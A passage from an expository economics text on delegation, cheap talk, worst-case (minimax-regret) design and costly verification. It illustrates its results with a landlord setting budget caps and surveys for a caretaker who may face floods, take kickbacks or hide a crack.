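The kickback case resembles investors' problem with stock analysts, who may want to inform them or may have a reason to praise the stock. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found that any uncertainty about the analyst's incentives makes full revelation impossible. Under certain conditions, an honest analyst can credibly convey bad news but never good news.

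The landlord's equilibrium has the same asymmetry. She believes a caretaker who says that little is needed, because nobody with a kickback would say so, but she cannot believe a claim that £9,800 is needed, even when it is true.

Morgan and Stocken's impossibility result rules out full revelation as soon as there is any doubt about whether the adviser has been bought, but the landlord's loss need not be large. In this example, as kickbacks become rarer, the cap implied by the top message rises towards £10,000, and the loss falls to zero roughly in proportion to the probability of a kickback.

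Morgan and Stocken also found that categorical rankings, like those that brokerages commonly use, arise as equilibria. To see one way this can happen, suppose instead that the caretaker is honest with probability 99 per cent and otherwise wants £1,000 too much, whatever the building needs. If he asked for exactly what he wants, a request for £6,000 would mean a need of £6,000 with probability 99 per cent and £5,000 with probability 1 per cent, so the landlord would deduct £10. An honest caretaker would then ask for more than he wants to offset the deduction, so exact requests cannot be an equilibrium.

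The caretaker can report needs above £1,000 only as intervals, of which there are about twenty, the widest spanning around £850. He can report needs below £1,000 almost exactly, because a caretaker who wants £1,000 more than is needed never wants a budget that small. The landlord's loss is about 0.0004.

When bias is improbable, a modest one still affects nearly every report, while a huge one affects only the largest reports. The caretaker with a kickback always asks for the largest amount in the range, as the landlord can expect. A caretaker who wants £1,000 too much asks for the same amounts as an honest one whose building needs slightly more.

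Advisers could be required to disclose their bias, but Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that in many settings both parties do better without disclosure. Hiding the bias allows the more biased type of adviser to communicate more precisely. It may also help the less biased type do so when the types are biased in different directions.

### How a hidden crack spoils ordinary reports

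The crack appears one year in 100 and costs £20,000 to repair. Suppose, as before, that the caretaker hides it and is indifferent among the ordinary amounts, so that in crack years he makes each report as often as in ordinary years.

If he were exact in ordinary years, a report of £3,000 would mean a need of £3,000 with probability 0.99 and a crack with probability 0.01. The landlord's best response would be

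0.99 × £3,000 + 0.01 × £20,000 = £3,170.

A caretaker who honestly reported that his building needs £3,000 would get £170 too much, so he would do better to report about £2,830, which she would raise to £3,000. Once she expects this, she adds more, and exact reporting breaks down even though they agree completely in ordinary years.

The effect is the same as that of a bias. Write p for the probability of a crack and H for the action it requires. If an ordinary interval has midpoint m, the landlord responds to the message for that interval with (1 − p)m + pH. At a boundary a between two intervals, the honest caretaker must be indifferent, so a lies halfway between her two responses. Solving for the average of the two midpoints gives

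average of the midpoints = a − p(H − a)/(1 − p).

With an ordinary biased caretaker and a landlord who fears no crack, the right-hand side would be a + b(a). Her suspicion therefore works like a bias of

b(θ) = −p(H − θ)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and H = 2, the honest caretaker has to communicate as if he wanted £202 less than she does when nothing is needed, and £101 less when the building needs £10,000. Each interval must be shorter than the one below it by four times the gap at the boundary between them.

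At most seven intervals fit, with boundaries at £3,099, £5,515, £7,346, £8,666, £9,528 and £9,967. An eighth would require a range of at least £13,500. All repairs under £3,100 share a single message, although the caretaker has no reason to misreport a small repair such as a leaking tap.

The landlord's loss is 0.0274 when she relies on seven messages. Of this, 0.0231 is unavoidable as long as he hides the crack in this way, and 0.0043 comes from vagueness in ordinary reports. If she lets him spend freely instead, her loss is 0.0233. She would like to add between £100 and £200 to every budget he chooses, but his choices stay exact because she has promised not to.

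Reports can be finer when the crack is rarer, but they improve slowly. At most 21 messages are possible if the crack appears one year in 1,000, and at most 66 if it appears one year in 10,000.

The size of the hidden need also matters. If the crack would take £257,500 to repair and still appears one year in 100, no message is informative in this kind of equilibrium. The landlord has to allow for the chance that a report of "£3,000" conceals the crack, which makes honest reports about ordinary repairs useless. In the flood case, by contrast, the size of the divergence matters no more to advice than to the cap.

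### A concealer who asks for as little as possible

The seven-message equilibrium depends on the caretaker's indifference in crack years. If he preferred smaller budgets even slightly, he would always send the lowest message. Relying on exact indifference makes equilibria fragile in other cheap-talk models too. Steg and colleagues cite a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in a class of games where the sender's preferences never depend on the state, slight uncertainty about those preferences eliminates every informative equilibrium. Steg and colleagues instead study a two-state model in which the receiver knows the sender's preferences, but these may depend slightly on the state. The best payoff the sender can get through cheap talk is robust to this change.

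Communication survives for the caretaker as well, because in 99 years out of 100 he does care what the landlord spends. If he always sends the lowest message in a crack year, there is an equilibrium in which concealment spoils only the lowest reports. He reports needs above some amount a exactly, and she follows those reports. For anything smaller, and for the crack, he says "very little". An honest caretaker whose building needs just under a could get a by exaggerating slightly, so "very little" must also lead to a budget of a. This budget is her best response when

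(1 − p)a²/2 = p(H − a).

The left side measures her wish to spend less because this message is sent in ordinary years, and the right side measures her wish to spend more because there may be a crack. With p = 0.01 and H = 2, a is 0.191, or £1,912. A building that needs £300 gets £1,912, because there is a 5 per cent probability of a crack when the report is "very little". She has no reason to doubt any larger report.

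This is the reverse of the kickback equilibrium. It has the same outcome as the best floor, £1,912, for a caretaker who takes the lowest permitted budget whenever there is a crack, so the landlord again gains nothing from the promise.

Her loss is 0.035, more than with seven messages. The part from ordinary years is about half as large (0.0023 instead of 0.0046), but the crack now always gets £1,912, whereas a concealer who spreads his reports gets about £5,000 on average. Without the floor he would spend nothing on the crack, and her loss would be 0.04.

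| Rare event, probability 1% | Best limit on actions | Most informative advice | Fixed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.083 |
| Kickback | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.083 |
| Crack, reports spread over the ordinary ones | about 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.105 |
| Crack, always the lowest report | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.105 |

### When the conflict is small in every state

Suspicion of a crack turns a large disagreement in rare states into a small one in all the others. In *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, Dilmé (2022) derived the value of advice when the bias is small but varies with the state in almost any way. He writes the bias as βb(θ), where β is its size and b(θ) its shape, and studies the efficient equilibria as β shrinks.

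When the state is uniform, the boundary condition makes neighbouring intervals differ in length by four times the bias. For short intervals, this means that the squared length changes at a rate of eight times the bias as one moves along the range. Dilmé defines the coarseness of communication, c(θ), as the limit of the squared length of the interval containing θ, divided by β. It satisfies

c′(θ) = 8b(θ).

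Coarseness starts from zero at what Dilmé calls the communicable state, which the sender can report almost exactly. This state is either one end of the range or an agreement state where, on both sides, the sender wants actions farther from that state than the receiver does. Each party's expected loss is approximately β times the average of c(θ)/12.

For the hidden crack, β is close to p and the shape is −(2 − θ), so the communicable state is at the top, £10,000. The formula gives a loss from vagueness of 4p/9, or 0.0044, compared with the 0.0043 found above. The approximation is rougher for larger biases. For the caretaker who wants 10 per cent more than the building needs, it gives 0.011, and the exact loss is 0.0098. For the caretaker who wants 10 per cent less, it gives 0.022, and the exact loss is 0.0247.

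In Dilmé's model, then, a small conflict causes a small loss. The loss from advice is proportional to the size of the bias, and the loss from full freedom is proportional to its square. Dessein had found the same in a narrower setting. In the crack case, full freedom adds 0.0002 to the unavoidable loss, while advice adds 0.0043. If a crack were a tenth as likely, the loss added by full freedom would fall to about a hundredth of its value, and the loss added by advice to about a tenth.

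When some states are more likely than others, the principal's response to an interval shifts from the midpoint towards the more likely end. Dilmé treats this shift as a bias on the principal's part. If high states are less likely, she chooses an action below the midpoint, which adds to her conflict with an agent who wants higher actions and makes his reports coarser.

Reducing the conflict doesn't always improve communication. Dilmé's example is a central banker whose announcements lean towards a long-term goal. Suppose a caretaker leans slightly towards £6,000, wanting a little more than the landlord when needs are lower and a little less when they are higher. His intervals widen as needs rise from zero to £6,000, then narrow. Halving his lean above £6,000 slows the narrowing and, according to the formula, increases both parties' losses by about 4 per cent. If the bias has the same sign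 in every state, as it does with the hidden crack, any reduction improves communication, provided the communicable state stays where it is.

Swapping the two parties' roles reverses the sign of the bias, which can also affect how well they communicate. Dilmé shows that, with a uniformly distributed state, communication is at least as good when the bias rises with the state as it is with the roles reversed. Suppose two workers want to match their effort to what a project needs, but one finds effort harder. The worker who finds it easier should report and the other should decide, because they then disagree least in the states they can discuss most precisely.

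Dilmé's formula does not cover the flood example, because he assumes that the bias changes continuously and that the states where the two parties agree are isolated points. There, the caretaker agrees with the landlord across 99 per cent of the range, and then the bias jumps.

### When nobody is sure what the other believes

In all these examples, the caretaker knows exactly how the landlord will interpret each message, and the landlord knows this. Miura and Yamashita (2018), in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, show how much this assumption matters. In their model, everyone knows that the sender's bias lies between −ε and ε, where ε may be arbitrarily small, but the parties may disagree about its exact value or about what the other believes about it.

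If ε is £10, a caretaker who thinks the landlord takes him literally asks for up to £10 more than the building needs. A landlord who expects this deducts up to £10. A caretaker who expects the deduction asks for up to £20 too much, and a landlord who expects that deducts up to £20. After 100 such steps the adjustments can reach £1,000, and the steps can continue indefinitely. If the landlord and caretaker stop at different points in this chain, she may deduct too much or too little.

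Miura and Yamashita prove that for every positive ε there are beliefs under which any action can follow any state. This holds in every equilibrium in which parties who are sure that they share a belief in zero bias communicate exactly. (The state in their model can be any number, so the errors have no ceiling.)

One may object that people in this chain are systematically wrong about each other, and that the theorem gives no probability for the large errors. Miura and Yamashita therefore give a second example, in which all beliefs come from one shared probability distribution. With ε = 0.1, there are three possibilities:

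- With probability 10 per cent, the sender has no bias and the receiver is nearly sure of it.
- With probability 89.9 per cent, he has a bias and she knows its exact size.
- With probability 0.1 per cent, he has a bias, but she is nearly sure that he has none.

In the equilibrium they construct, a biased sender exaggerates by 900 times his bias. A receiver who knows the bias subtracts the exaggeration and takes exactly the action she wants. A receiver who thinks there is no bias believes him, and because the bias can be as large as 0.1, her action can be off by as much as 90. The sender accepts this risk because, averaged over both kinds of receiver, the action is exactly what he wants.

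The misunderstanding happens once in 1,000 encounters, but the receiver's expected loss is 2.7 and grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero. A small chance of divergence therefore does great damage here, although the parties diverge only in their beliefs about each other and their interests are almost identical. The example shows that this can happen but does not predict that it will. It treats every state on an unlimited scale as equally likely, and Miura and Yamashita do not show that all equilibria of this kind are as bad.

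They also find that the damage occurs only if different receivers interpret the same message differently and different senders expect different reactions to it. If either condition is missing, the set of actions that can follow a given state is bounded.

Delegation avoids the problem, because a caretaker who may spend what he likes doesn't need to guess how the landlord will interpret a request. If his bias is at most £10, his spending is within £10 of what she wants, whatever either of them believes about the other.

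## What if nobody knows how likely the rare states are?

The best cap against a kickback falls from £9,901 to £9,091 as the chance of a kickback rises from one year in 10,000 to one year in 100. A landlord who has never met a corrupt caretaker cannot tell from experience which cap to set. Worst-case design lets her choose without knowing how likely each state is. She works out her loss in every possible state under each rule, then adopts the rule whose largest loss is smallest. If a rule includes a lottery, her loss in a state is the average over the lottery's outcomes.

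Economists call this criterion minimax regret, where regret is the gap between what the principal gets and what she would have got if she had known the state. A landlord who knew the state would lose nothing, so in this model her regret equals her loss. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) solved the problem for biases that only rise or only fall with the state. The paper by He and colleagues merges that work with a second team's independent solution.

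### A constant bias

Suppose the caretaker always wants b too much, and the building may need anything from nothing to £10,000. If the landlord must pick a single permitted set, He and colleagues show that the smallest worst loss she can achieve is

min(b², 1/4).

Whenever a permitted budget is the caretaker's favourite in some state, he chooses it in that state and overspends by the full b, so her worst loss is at least b². She can avoid this only by leaving him no useful choice. The best fixed budget is £5,000, which is wrong by at most £5,000. So she gives him complete freedom if b is below one half (£5,000) and none if it is above.

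Limits that reduce her average loss do not help her here. With a caretaker who always wants £1,000 too much, the £9,000 cap reduced her expected loss from 0.010 to 0.0087. Her worst loss is 0.010 with or without the cap, because he still overspends by £1,000 in every year when the cap does not bind.

Randomizing can reduce the landlord's worst loss. When b = ½, freedom and the fixed decision both have a worst loss of 0.25. If she instead spends £2,500 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the caretaker choose anything from £5,000 to £10,000, her worst expected loss falls to 0.1875. The small budget's losses are largest in expensive years, when the free choice's are smallest, so mixing the two evens out her losses. The worst loss occurs when the building needs nothing, £5,000 or £10,000.

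The best random rule reduces the worst loss to 0.166. It always permits a default budget of £4,080 and never permits anything between £4,080 and £5,920. What else it permits depends on a draw, which the caretaker sees before he chooses. The proof contains a recipe for the probabilities, and for b = ½ it gives these:

- With probability 46 per cent, he gets only the default.
- With probability 43 per cent, he may also choose anything from a randomly drawn floor, which is at least £5,920, up to £10,000.
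- With probability 11 per cent, the only alternative to the default is a single amount between £10,000 and £15,920.

The landlord permits nothing between £4,080 and £5,920 so that the caretaker will accept the £4,080 default when the building needs nothing. In that case the caretaker wants £5,000, which is equally far from both amounts, and he would take anything permitted in between. Every optimal random rule has this same default and gap. In general, the default is b(1 − ½e^(1−1/b)), and the worst loss is the square of the default.

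| Bias | Worst loss, best single permitted set | Worst loss, best random rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0815 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 |
| 0.7 | 0.2500 | 0.2228 |
| 0.9 | 0.2500 | 0.2473 |

For the £1,000 bias, the improvement from a lottery is about one part in 8,000, so it would hardly be worth the trouble. A lottery helps most when freedom and a fixed decision are about equally bad.

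To prove that no rule does better, He and colleagues look for the probabilities that would be hardest for the landlord. For b = ½, the building needs nothing in 18 per cent of years, £10,000 in 30 per cent, and something between nothing and £5,000 in the rest. For any need below £5,000, the average of all higher needs is exactly £5,000 more, which is the caretaker's favourite budget. The landlord would choose the same budget if she knew only that the need was above its actual level, so her forward bias is zero and she gains nothing by moving a cap. With these probabilities every rule has an expected loss of at least 0.166, so every rule's worst loss is at least 0.166 too.

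### How randomness replaces payments

The variance of a lottery over budgets makes both parties worse off. The landlord gains nothing from this variance when the probabilities are known and well behaved, but when she doesn't know them, she uses it to keep the caretaker honest.

Under the best rule for b = ½, a caretaker who reports that nothing is needed gets £4,080 for certain. One who reports £2,500 gets £5,984 on average, with a standard deviation of about £2,100. One who reports £5,000 or more gets £7,500 on average, with a standard deviation of about £3,200.

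Suppose nothing is needed and the caretaker would like £5,000. He reports truthfully because the £4,080 he then receives for certain gives him a smaller loss of utility than exaggerating would. Claiming a need of £1,160 would bring him £5,000 on average, but the variance would give him a loss of 0.019, compared with 0.0085 for the certain £4,080.

The general condition comes from the same trade-off. Write μ(θ) for the average budget after a report of θ and τ(θ) for its variance. If the caretaker exaggerates slightly, the average budget moves towards his ideal, which is worth 2(y_A − μ)μ′ to him per unit of exaggeration. To keep him honest, the variance must rise at the same rate:

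τ′(θ) = 2(y_A(θ) − μ(θ)) × μ′(θ).

The landlord could avoid the variance by giving him his ideal budget on average, but then she would bear the full bias. She could also stop responding to his reports, as she does once they pass £5,000.

The landlord can get the same result without drawing the whole permitted set at the start. She announces the floor, and the caretaker either accepts the default or applies for more. She then approves 54 per cent of applications by lottery, and the others get the default. The caretaker must see the floor before he applies, because otherwise he would be judging an average over all possible floors. According to He and colleagues, this resembles the way firms make a project clear a hurdle before they commit large sums, and it may help explain why investment comes in lumps. The comparison is loose, because firms reject projects on their merits, whereas this landlord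 turns down 46 per cent of applications whatever the building needs.

She also has to keep her word about the lottery. Once the caretaker has reported, both of them would rather have the average budget for certain than the lottery. If he expects her to give him the average instead, the variance no longer deters him.

### A bias that grows with the state

Suppose the caretaker wants to spend twice what the building needs, so that y_P(θ) = θ and y_A(θ) = 2θ. He and the landlord agree when the building needs nothing, but when it needs £10,000, he wants to spend £10,000 too much. If he can spend freely, the landlord's worst loss is 1.

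If she sets a fixed cap c, he overspends by at most c/2, which happens when his ideal budget is exactly c. When the building needs £10,000, he underspends by 1 − c. The two errors are equal at c = 2/3, where each is 1/3 and the worst loss is 1/9, or 0.111. Banning some budgets below the cap would not reduce this loss, because he would still choose the cap in both of those states.

The best random rule treats three ranges of need differently. McGovern and colleagues call them accommodation, calibrated randomization and pooling.

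In the top range, the building needs between £5,000 and £10,000. When it needs £5,000, the caretaker wants £10,000, the most the landlord could ever want, and he wants even more when it needs more than that. She gains nothing by distinguishing among these reports, so they all lead to the same lottery. Its average is £7,500, halfway between £5,000 and £10,000, which makes her equally badly off at both ends.

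In the middle range, the rule keeps her loss the same in every state. Write d(θ) for the amount by which the average budget exceeds the need. Her loss is d² + τ, and setting its rate of change to zero while keeping the caretaker honest gives

d′(θ) = d(θ)/b(θ) − 1.

Here b(θ) = θ, and the top range requires d = 0.25 at θ = 0.5. The solution is

d(θ) = θ × (½ − ln 2θ).

As needs fall, the average budget gets closer to the caretaker's ideal and the variance shrinks. At θ = 0.303, the average equals his ideal and the variance is zero.

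Below that point he spends as much as he wants. When the building needs £2,000 he spends £4,000, which gives the landlord a loss of 0.04. Her loss is already 0.092 in the middle range, so limiting his spending here would not improve her worst case.

Her worst loss is 0.303² = 0.092, compared with 0.111 under the fixed cap. She can achieve this with a random cap and no gap:

- £6,065 with probability one half
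- £10,000 with probability one quarter
- something in between with probability one quarter, where lower amounts are somewhat more likely than higher ones

If the caretaker wanted twice the need plus a fixed extra amount, a random cap would still be optimal as long as the extra was at most about £4,350. Above that, He and colleagues find that the default and gap are optimal again, because disagreement about even the smallest repairs then does too much harm. The default and gap are also optimal if the bias shrinks as needs rise, provided the caretaker always wants too much. For any bias that keeps one sign and only rises or only falls, they prove that a random permitted set can do as well as any lottery over budgets.

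### Agreement in the middle of the range

McGovern and colleagues also allow the two parties' ideal actions to cross. They solve the problem separately on each side of the agreement state and then join the solutions.

In one example, the caretaker overreacts, with y_A(θ) = 2θ − 1/3, and agrees with the landlord only when the building needs £3,333. On each side of that point, the problem is a smaller copy of the last example. The caretaker gets his own way when needs are between about £2,320 and £5,360. Above that range he faces a random cap, and below it a random floor. The worst loss is 0.041 when needs are above £3,333 and 0.010 when they are below, so the landlord's guarantee is 0.041.

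The cautious caretaker with y_A(θ) = 0.3 + 0.4θ, who agrees with her at £5,000 but underreacts to everything else, needs different treatment. If he is free to choose, her worst loss is 0.09. The best fixed menu, £2,500 and £7,500, reduces it to 0.0625. Applying McGovern and colleagues' formulas gives an average budget of

μ(θ) = 0.1875 + 0.625θ,

and a worst loss of 0.035. The budget is certain at the two ends of the range and most uncertain in the middle. When the building needs nothing, he gets exactly £1,875. When it needs £5,000, which is also what they both want to spend, he gets £5,000 on average with a standard deviation of £1,875.

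The landlord makes the budget risky in the one state where she and the caretaker agree so that he will still report unusual years. Suppose instead that a report of £5,000 brought £5,000 for certain, and the building needs £2,000. The caretaker would like to spend £3,800. If he reports truthfully, the rule gives him £3,125 on average and his loss is 0.027, but claiming an average year would reduce his loss to 0.014. An overreacting caretaker is already too eager to report extremes, so she can give him a certain budget when he reports an average year.

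If an underreacting agent's worst loss is larger on one side of the agreement state than on the other, the principal also adds variance to every report on the side with the smaller worst loss. Otherwise, an agent near the agreement state would pretend to be on the side with less risk. The principal doesn't need this adjustment with an overreacting agent, because the budget near the agreement state is certain on both sides.

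### When only a bound on the bias is known

Suppose the landlord no longer knows how the caretaker's bias depends on the state. She knows only that he never wants less than she does, and never wants more than b too much. Within those limits, his bias may vary with the state in any way. For example, it may be zero in most states and close to b in a few. He et al. prove that the best rule is the one for a caretaker who always wants b too much, with the same default, gap and guarantee.

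This is because she is never worse off with a less biased caretaker, whatever set of budgets she permits. A less biased caretaker never chooses a higher budget than a more biased one would. If he chooses a lower budget, he prefers it even though he leans towards overspending, so she must prefer it too. A rule that protects her from the full bias in every state therefore also protects her from any smaller bias. She cannot improve on it, because for all she knows he has the full bias in every state.

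This covers rare overreach, but the guarantee can be weak. Suppose the caretaker might want up to £50,000 too much in some state, and the landlord has no idea which. He might then choose any budget she could want at the wrong time, so her best guarantee comes from fixing the budget at £5,000, with a worst loss of 0.25. If she knows that he diverges only when needs exceed £9,900, she can cap the budget at £9,950, and her worst loss is 0.000025. The second guarantee is better because she knows where he diverges, although she doesn't know how often in either case.

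The result doesn't cover concealment, because an agent who wants an ordinary budget in an exceptional state wants less than the principal does.

### Knowing some of the probabilities

The principal in Tanner's model knows the probability of every possible bias, and with squared loss a single cap is best for her whatever those probabilities are. She would like to give more biased agents lower caps, but those agents want higher ones, so a menu of caps cannot separate them as she would like.

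Knowing the probabilities can reduce the landlord's expected loss, as in the case of the caretaker who has no bias with probability 99 per cent and otherwise wants £50,000 too much. Tanner's landlord, who knows these probabilities, sets a cap of £9,091 and expects to lose 0.0028. A landlord who knows only that the bias is at most £50,000 spends £5,000 every year. If Tanner's probabilities are correct, the second landlord's expected loss is 0.083, about thirty times as much.

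A principal may also know the average state but nothing else about its distribution. For example, she might know the total repair spending across many similar buildings but have no record of individual years. Hu and Li (2023) found that in this case a single interval is best if the principal does not randomize. In *Random Cap*, Jia (2026) allows lotteries and finds that when the bias is constant and smaller than the average state, the best rule is a random cap, which is strictly better than any fixed cap.

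When b = 0.25 and the average need is £5,000, Jia's cap in the landlord's units is £10,000 with probability one half, £5,000 with probability about 7 per cent, and otherwise somewhere in between. This guarantees her an expected loss of at most 0.0540. If she didn't know the average, the best she could guarantee would be 0.0594, and she would need the default and the gap to do it.

The gap disappears because the known average limits how often the building can need nothing. Without a known average, this could happen every year, so she must limit the caretaker's spending in that state. If needs average £5,000, years of low need must be balanced by years of high need, when she loses less under the rule. She can therefore accept a loss of 0.0625 when nothing is needed, although this is above her guarantee.

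In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) instead assume that the principal assigns probabilities to the states but guards against the worst case for the agent's preferences. They argue that preferences are harder to measure, especially in a long-lived institution where agents come and go. In *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) propose a general framework for designers who have beliefs about only some of what agents know, with delegation as one application.

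The design also depends on what the landlord knows about how the states are related. If a caretaker looks after several buildings, she might give him one total budget, so that spending more on one leaves less for the others. This can help when she knows that the buildings' needs vary independently. McGovern and colleagues show that if she knows nothing about the joint distribution, and each party has the same preferences for every building, she gains nothing by linking the budgets. All the buildings might need the same amount in the same year, and then a shared budget gives her no further information.

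### Should the worst state decide?

An obvious objection to worst-case design is that it lets a state that may never occur govern every decision. He and colleagues reply that the principal need not expect the worst case, because a rule that meets the criterion is guaranteed to perform well in every state. This answers the charge that she is irrationally pessimistic, but the guarantee still leaves her with worse outcomes in the states that do occur than she could otherwise get.

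When the caretaker wants twice the need, replacing the fixed cap of £6,667 with the random cap reduces the worst loss from 0.111 to 0.092. If every need is in fact equally likely, the expected loss rises moderately, from 0.037 to 0.053, or about 40 per cent.

The flood, the kickback and the hidden crack show how much the expected loss from using a worst-case rule can vary. None of them fits the 2026 theorems, which require that the bias be smooth and change in only one direction, and that both ideal actions rise with the state. But the worst-case rules are easy to find directly. The table gives the landlord's expected losses if each event actually occurs one year in 100.

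| Rare event | Worst-case rule | Expected loss under that rule | Expected loss with the best rule for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | cap of £9,950 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Kickback | cap of £7,500 | 0.0058 | 0.0019 |
| Hidden crack | £10,000 every year | 0.34 | about 0.023 |

With the flood, the guarantee is free, because the cap binds only in flood years.

The worst-case cap against the kickback is £7,500, halfway between the £5,000 that the building needs in a kickback year and the £10,000 that it might need in an honest one. With this cap, the landlord behaves as if kickbacks came one year in nine. She would set the same cap even if they came once in a million years, and she would refuse part of every honest request above it.

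Because of the hidden crack, she stops delegating. If she permits any amount below £10,000, the caretaker might spend only that on a crack that needs £20,000. So she spends £10,000 every year, even if nothing is needed, and ignores everything he knows. Her expected loss is about fifteen times what it would be if she let him choose.

A rough guess at the probability would often serve her better. Suppose she believes that kickbacks come one year in 10,000 and sets a cap of £9,901, when they really come one year in 100. Her expected loss is 0.0024, compared with 0.0019 for the right cap of £9,091. If she refuses to guess and sets the £7,500 cap, her loss is 0.0058, so even a guess that is wrong by a factor of 100 is much better than none. The £7,500 cap is better than the £9,091 one only if kickbacks come more often than about one year in 22.

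The case for the guarantee is stronger when a wrong guess could ruin the landlord, or when the agent influences which states arise. A builder who learns that the cap is £9,901 has more reason to offer a kickback than one facing a cap of £7,500, and the landlord's records from before the cap would not show this.

The worst-case rule also requires the landlord to judge rare events, because she must still decide which states are possible. If she thinks a crack could cost £30,000 to repair instead of £20,000, the rule raises her yearly budget from £10,000 to £15,000. If she leaves cracks off the list, the rule lets the caretaker spend whatever he likes. A landlord who assigned probabilities to the states could include the £30,000 crack with a tiny weight and barely change her budget.

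## What does checking the state add to limits on actions?

A permitted set controls which budgets the caretaker can use, but not when he uses them. If the landlord permits £55,000 because some floods require it, the caretaker can also spend £55,000 after a flood that requires £12,000. To prevent this, she could pay a surveyor to find out what the building needs, and allow the large budget only when the survey shows it is needed. Surveys cost money, so she has to decide when to order one.

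### A cap with an escape clause

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) add such checks to the standard delegation model. The principal sets a rule, and the agent decides whether to request a check, which reveals the state exactly and costs the principal φ. Halac and Yared ask when the best rule is a "threshold with an escape clause", which lets the agent take any action up to a cap without a check. If he requests a check and the state is above a second threshold, he gets the principal's ideal action for that state. If the state is lower, she punishes him, for example with a budget below the cap.

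Many organizations use rules of this kind. Division managers can ask headquarters to review a project that exceeds their budget limit. Germany revised its fiscal rule in 2010 to let the government borrow more, with parliament's approval, after natural disasters and in emergencies outside its control.

Large floods show where the two thresholds fall. As before, they come one year in 100 and need anything from £10,000 to £100,000, and the best cap alone leaves the landlord with an expected loss of 0.068. Now let her set a cap c and order a survey, at his request, only if the need exceeds t. The floods she doesn't check need between £10,000 and t, so the best cap is halfway between those amounts. At t, correcting the budget must be worth exactly what the survey costs, so (t − c)² = φ. Together these conditions give

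c = 1 + √φ and t = 1 + 2√φ.

If a survey costs as much as a £1,000 error (φ = 0.01), the cap is £11,000 and the escape clause starts at £12,000. Her expected loss falls to 0.0001, and nearly all of it is surveyors' fees.

The clause also helps against kickbacks, although the surveyor never visits in a kickback year. The building needs £5,000 in that year, so a survey would expose the caretaker, and he takes the cap instead. But the landlord can now set a much lower cap, because an honest caretaker with a large need can ask for more. If a survey costs as much as a £300 error, the best cap is about £5,450, and surveys start at needs of about £5,750. She orders a survey in 42 years out of 100, and her expected loss is 0.0004, compared with 0.0019 under the best cap alone. Part of this reduction comes from the lower cap, which limits what the caretaker can take in a kickback year.

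### When is an escape clause the best rule?

Halac and Yared assume that the agent wants more than the principal does in every state. They prove that the escape clause is optimal if checking is worth using at all and its cost is low enough. Checking every state is never optimal, however low the cost, because the principal can offer a small budget without a check. Since the agent wants more than she does, he accepts it only when he needs hardly any more, so she saves the cost of the check and loses almost nothing.

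A rule that checks some states but leaves higher ones unchecked leads to overspending, because the agent must prefer being checked to claiming a higher state. Halac and Yared show that the unchecked budgets above the checked range must therefore be at least as large as the agent's own ideal at the top of that range. For the flood caretaker, the overspending just above that range is about £50,000.

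When the bias is small, this overspending may be cheaper than more checks. Take the caretaker who always wants £1,000 too much, and a survey that costs as much as a £1,000 error. Under the £9,000 cap the landlord loses 0.0087, and adding an escape clause saves her nothing. She does better with the following rule:

- He may spend up to £3,000, or between £7,000 and £9,000, without a survey.
- If he requests a survey and the need is between £4,000 and £5,000, he gets exactly what the building needs.
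- If the survey finds a need between £5,000 and £5,750, he gets a little more than the building needs, up to £750 extra at the top.
- If it finds any other need, he gets a punishment.

The surveys between £4,000 and £5,750 allow her to hold him to £3,000 when the building needs a little less than £4,000. Without them, she would have to permit more in the middle or let him jump to £7,000. Her loss falls to 0.0075, including the cost of the surveys. Halac and Yared use similar examples, also with a uniform state and quadratic losses, to show that an escape clause is not always optimal at intermediate costs.

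In this example, their guarantee for cheap checks applies only when the survey costs less than about 0.0003, equivalent to a £180 error, although the escape clause may remain optimal at somewhat higher costs. The guarantee does not cover the flood caretaker, who agrees with the landlord in ordinary years, so the flood figures come from direct calculation.

These rules also require the landlord to keep promises that she will regret. In the flood example with a cap of £11,000, suppose the caretaker requests a survey that finds a need of £11,500. Under the rule she must punish him, but by then she would rather give him £11,500. If he knows that she will relent, he requests a survey whenever the need exceeds the cap. The unchecked floods then need less than the cap, so she lowers it, and this repeats until the cap reaches £10,000 and she checks every flood. Her loss is still about 0.0001.

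Halac and Yared find that if the principal cannot commit to a budget she will regret after a check, or after the agent declines one, the escape clause is the best rule whenever checking is worth its cost. The agent, not the principal, is then indifferent at the point where checks begin.

### A caretaker who never asks

An escape clause works only if the agent wants to exceed his limit. The caretaker who hides a crack wants an ordinary budget, which the cap already allows, so he never requests a survey and the landlord must order it herself.

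Suppose that a survey always finds the crack and that he acts the same whether or not he expects a survey. Her average loss from the hidden crack, a £20,000 repair needed one year in 100, is 0.023. A survey ordered before she sees his budget is worth the same amount, as much as avoiding a £1,530 error every year. If a survey costs less than it is worth, she should order one every year, and if it costs more, she should never order one. Surveying in half of the years gives half the benefit for half the cost, so it is never better than both of these policies.

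She can do slightly better by seeing his budget before deciding whether to survey. If he hides a crack, her loss is 4 when he spends nothing and 1 when he spends £10,000, so a survey reduces her expected loss by between 0.01 and 0.04. If a survey adds 0.02 to her loss, she would survey only when he spends less than about £5,900. But if he learns this, he can spend £6,000 whenever he hides a crack, and her surveys will find nothing.

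Deterrence could also make random surveys more valuable. If neglect causes the crack and the person responsible fears discovery, a survey in one year out of five might persuade him to maintain the building. The surveys would then prevent some cracks as well as find others.

### What an independent signal adds

A cheap sensor on the wall would tell the landlord when a survey is most likely to find something. Suppose it sounds an alarm in 90 per cent of crack years and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of ordinary years. It then sounds in about 6 years out of 100, and the probability of a crack after an alarm is

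0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495) = 15 per cent.

A survey after an alarm is worth 0.36 more than leaving his budget alone, about fifteen times its value without the sensor. If there is no alarm, a survey is worth only 0.0025. If a survey costs 0.05, she would never order one without the sensor. With the sensor, she orders one after each alarm, and her expected loss falls from 0.023 to 0.005, including the cost of the surveys. A little under half of the remaining loss comes from the one crack in ten that the sensor misses.

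The sensor has to be outside the caretaker's control. If he can switch it off in crack years, silence no longer reassures her and the only alarms are false ones.

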